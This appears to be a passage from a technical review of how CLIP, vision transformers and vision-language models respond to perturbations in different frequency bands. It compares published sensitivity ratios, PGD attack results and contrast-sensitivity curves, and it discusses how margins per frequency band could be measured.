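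For ViT-B/16, 11% of the gradient's energy was at low frequencies and 89% at other frequencies. In a linear classifier, these shares would give another estimate of the margin ratio, with the low-frequency margin √(89/11) ≈ 2.8 times as large as the margin at other frequencies. They don't imply that CLIP is less sensitive to each low-frequency wave. The paper does not give the cutoff frequency for these shares, but a circle containing 11% of the waves has a radius of 42 cycles. If the cutoff was lower than that, the average low-frequency wave had more of the gradient's energy than the average higher-frequency wave.

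Capping the change per pixel instead of its Euclidean length may explain some of the remaining gap between 2.8 and 8. A high-frequency change can jump from the upper limit to the lower one between neighbouring pixels and so stay at the cap almost everywhere, while a smooth change has to pass through the values in between. A single wave that peaks at the cap has a root-mean-square size of 0.71 times the cap, and a mixture of many waves usually has less. The cap can't explain the whole result, because Sharma and colleagues also capped the change per pixel when they compared equal-sized sets of frequencies, and they found low frequencies the most effective on NASNet.

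Zero-shot use is probably not the main reason either. The difference between frequency bands also appeared in the experiment that moved the embeddings, which used only the image encoder, without captions or classes. The choice of test set cannot explain the gradient shares, because they came from ImageNet.

The higher frequencies seem to matter more to CLIP than to an ImageNet ResNet-50. The results of Guo and colleagues implied that the lowest 1.6% of the frequencies held about 40% of the ResNet-50's sensitivity. CLIP's whole low-frequency band, which was probably wider, held about 11%. One figure comes from completed attacks and the other from gradients, but I think a gap this large is hard to attribute to method alone. The comparison doesn't show that CLIP's margins fall as frequency rises.

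### A ratio of low- to high-frequency sensitivity

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, compared frequencies in CLIP without capping the change per pixel. They took two images from different classes and gradually replaced one frequency band of the first with the same band of the second. Along the way they recorded the score z of a class. The sensitivity in band k is the total movement of the score divided by the Euclidean length of the path:

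S_k = average of Σ |z_(q+1) − z_q| / ‖x₁ᵏ − x₂ᵏ‖,

where x₁ᵏ and x₂ᵏ are the parts of the two images in that band. The low band covers the first 25% of the frequency range and the high band the last 20%. The researchers divide low-frequency sensitivity by high-frequency sensitivity and treat a large ratio as a sign of simplicity bias.

The table gives the results for CLIP with two convolutional encoders and one transformer. The zero-shot rows are averages over five datasets. The other rows give results after further training on CIFAR-10.

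| Image encoder | Use | Low | High | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zero-shot | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-101 | Zero-shot | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50 | Trained on CIFAR-10 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-101 | Trained on CIFAR-10 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | Trained on CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 |

In zero-shot use, both convolutional encoders were about twice as sensitive to high frequencies, and four to five times as sensitive on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, two sets of difficult photographs. This supports the CLIP result of Nie and colleagues with a Euclidean measure and a different architecture, so neither the pixel cap nor the transformer can fully explain it. A wide band also has no advantage here, because each path follows the difference between two real images instead of a worst-case direction found by search.

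The measure can understate sensitivity to low frequencies, though. Photographs differ far more at low frequencies, so the low-frequency path is much longer. If the score changes quickly at first and then levels off, dividing by that longer path makes the sensitivity look small. Accuracy gives a different impression of which frequencies these encoders use. On ImageNet-O, low frequencies alone gave the ResNet-50 version 35.2% accuracy, the middle band added 19.5 points, and the high band added only 1.7.

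After training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was above 1 for ResNet-50 and the transformer but below 1 for ResNet-101. Chang and colleagues suspect numerical instability in one of the other ResNet-101 measurements. The table includes only one transformer, and the ratios for its two convolutional encoders fall on opposite sides of 1, so it can't support a general rule about depth or architecture.

The researchers also changed the ratio deliberately, by rescaling the transformer's internal normalisation layers before the CIFAR-10 training. A higher ratio came with less robustness to PGD attacks of up to 0.03 per pixel:

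| Ratio | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.64 | 97.7% | 32.5% | 90.6% |
| 3.18 | 98.1% | 21.7% | 92.6% |
| 3.31 | 98.0% | 17.3% | 90.6% |

This trend did not appear with Pixle, an attack that uses the network's scores but not its gradients. The rescaling may therefore have made the gradients easier for PGD to follow without bringing the boundaries much closer. Either way, greater reliance on low frequencies did not make the transformer more robust, which agrees with what Shao and colleagues found in convolutional networks.

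### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions in words. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-OneVision families. Their frequency experiments used SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

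Random high-frequency noise changed these models' answers as readily as low-frequency noise did, whereas models that depend mainly on coarse content should withstand high-frequency noise. PGD attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel succeeded more than 79% of the time, whether they could use all frequencies, only low ones or only high ones. Removing frequencies step by step lowered the models' confidence smoothly, with no sudden drop at any one band.

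Wani and colleagues conclude that the answers depend on how low and high frequencies line up. Their results show that both ranges matter, but not that their alignment does. Shifting an image's high frequencies by a few pixels relative to the low ones could test this while leaving the energy in each band unchanged. The attack results also can't show which band needs the smallest change, because the budget is large enough for attacks to succeed this often in every band.

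The models are also unstable in ways that the energy in a frequency band can't explain. Shifting an image sideways, with the pixels that leave one edge returning at the other, doesn't change the energy of any Fourier wave. Yet these shifts changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer at least once for 16.8% of the images.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, borrowed a test from research on human vision. They showed eight open models images of noise limited to one frequency range, at 160 levels of contrast, and asked whether there was a pattern in the image. To the share of "yes" answers at contrast c they fitted the curve

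P(c) = 1 − exp( −(c/α)^β ),

where α and β set its position and steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which the model says "yes" half the time, α(ln 2)^(1/β), and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. People are most sensitive at 4 to 6 cycles per degree of visual angle, or 16 to 24 cycles across these images. Some models had a similar peak, while others had flatter or steadily sloping curves.

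The researchers then tested whether the curves predicted mistakes on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. In one test they added noise in one frequency range at a time, and in another they removed part of the photograph's content in that range. Every change had the same root-mean-square size, and so the same Euclidean length on images of equal size. InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where they detected patterns best, and adding noise reduced accuracy more than removing content did.

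This is the fairest comparison between frequencies among the vision-language experiments here, because the perturbations have the same norm. However, the noise is random, although the paper calls it adversarial, so the test resembles a Fourier heat map more than a margin measurement. The published comparison also covers only two models from one family, chosen because their sensitivity peaks at middle frequencies. The curves also depend partly on how the question is worded, since rewording it considerably changed some models' answers.

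### What a margin measurement would need

None of the experiments above repeats the 2020 measurement of margins in each frequency band, so they do not show whether margins rise with frequency in CLIP, DINOv2 or vision-language models as they do in ImageNet convolutional networks.

DeepFool would need little adaptation for CLIP or for a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, since both give a score for every class. For multiple-choice questions, Wani and colleagues already record the gap between the log-probabilities of the best and second-best answers. They call this gap the margin, although it measures confidence rather than distance to the decision boundary. Dividing the gap by the length of its gradient within each DCT block would give a first linear estimate of the distance to the boundary within that block.
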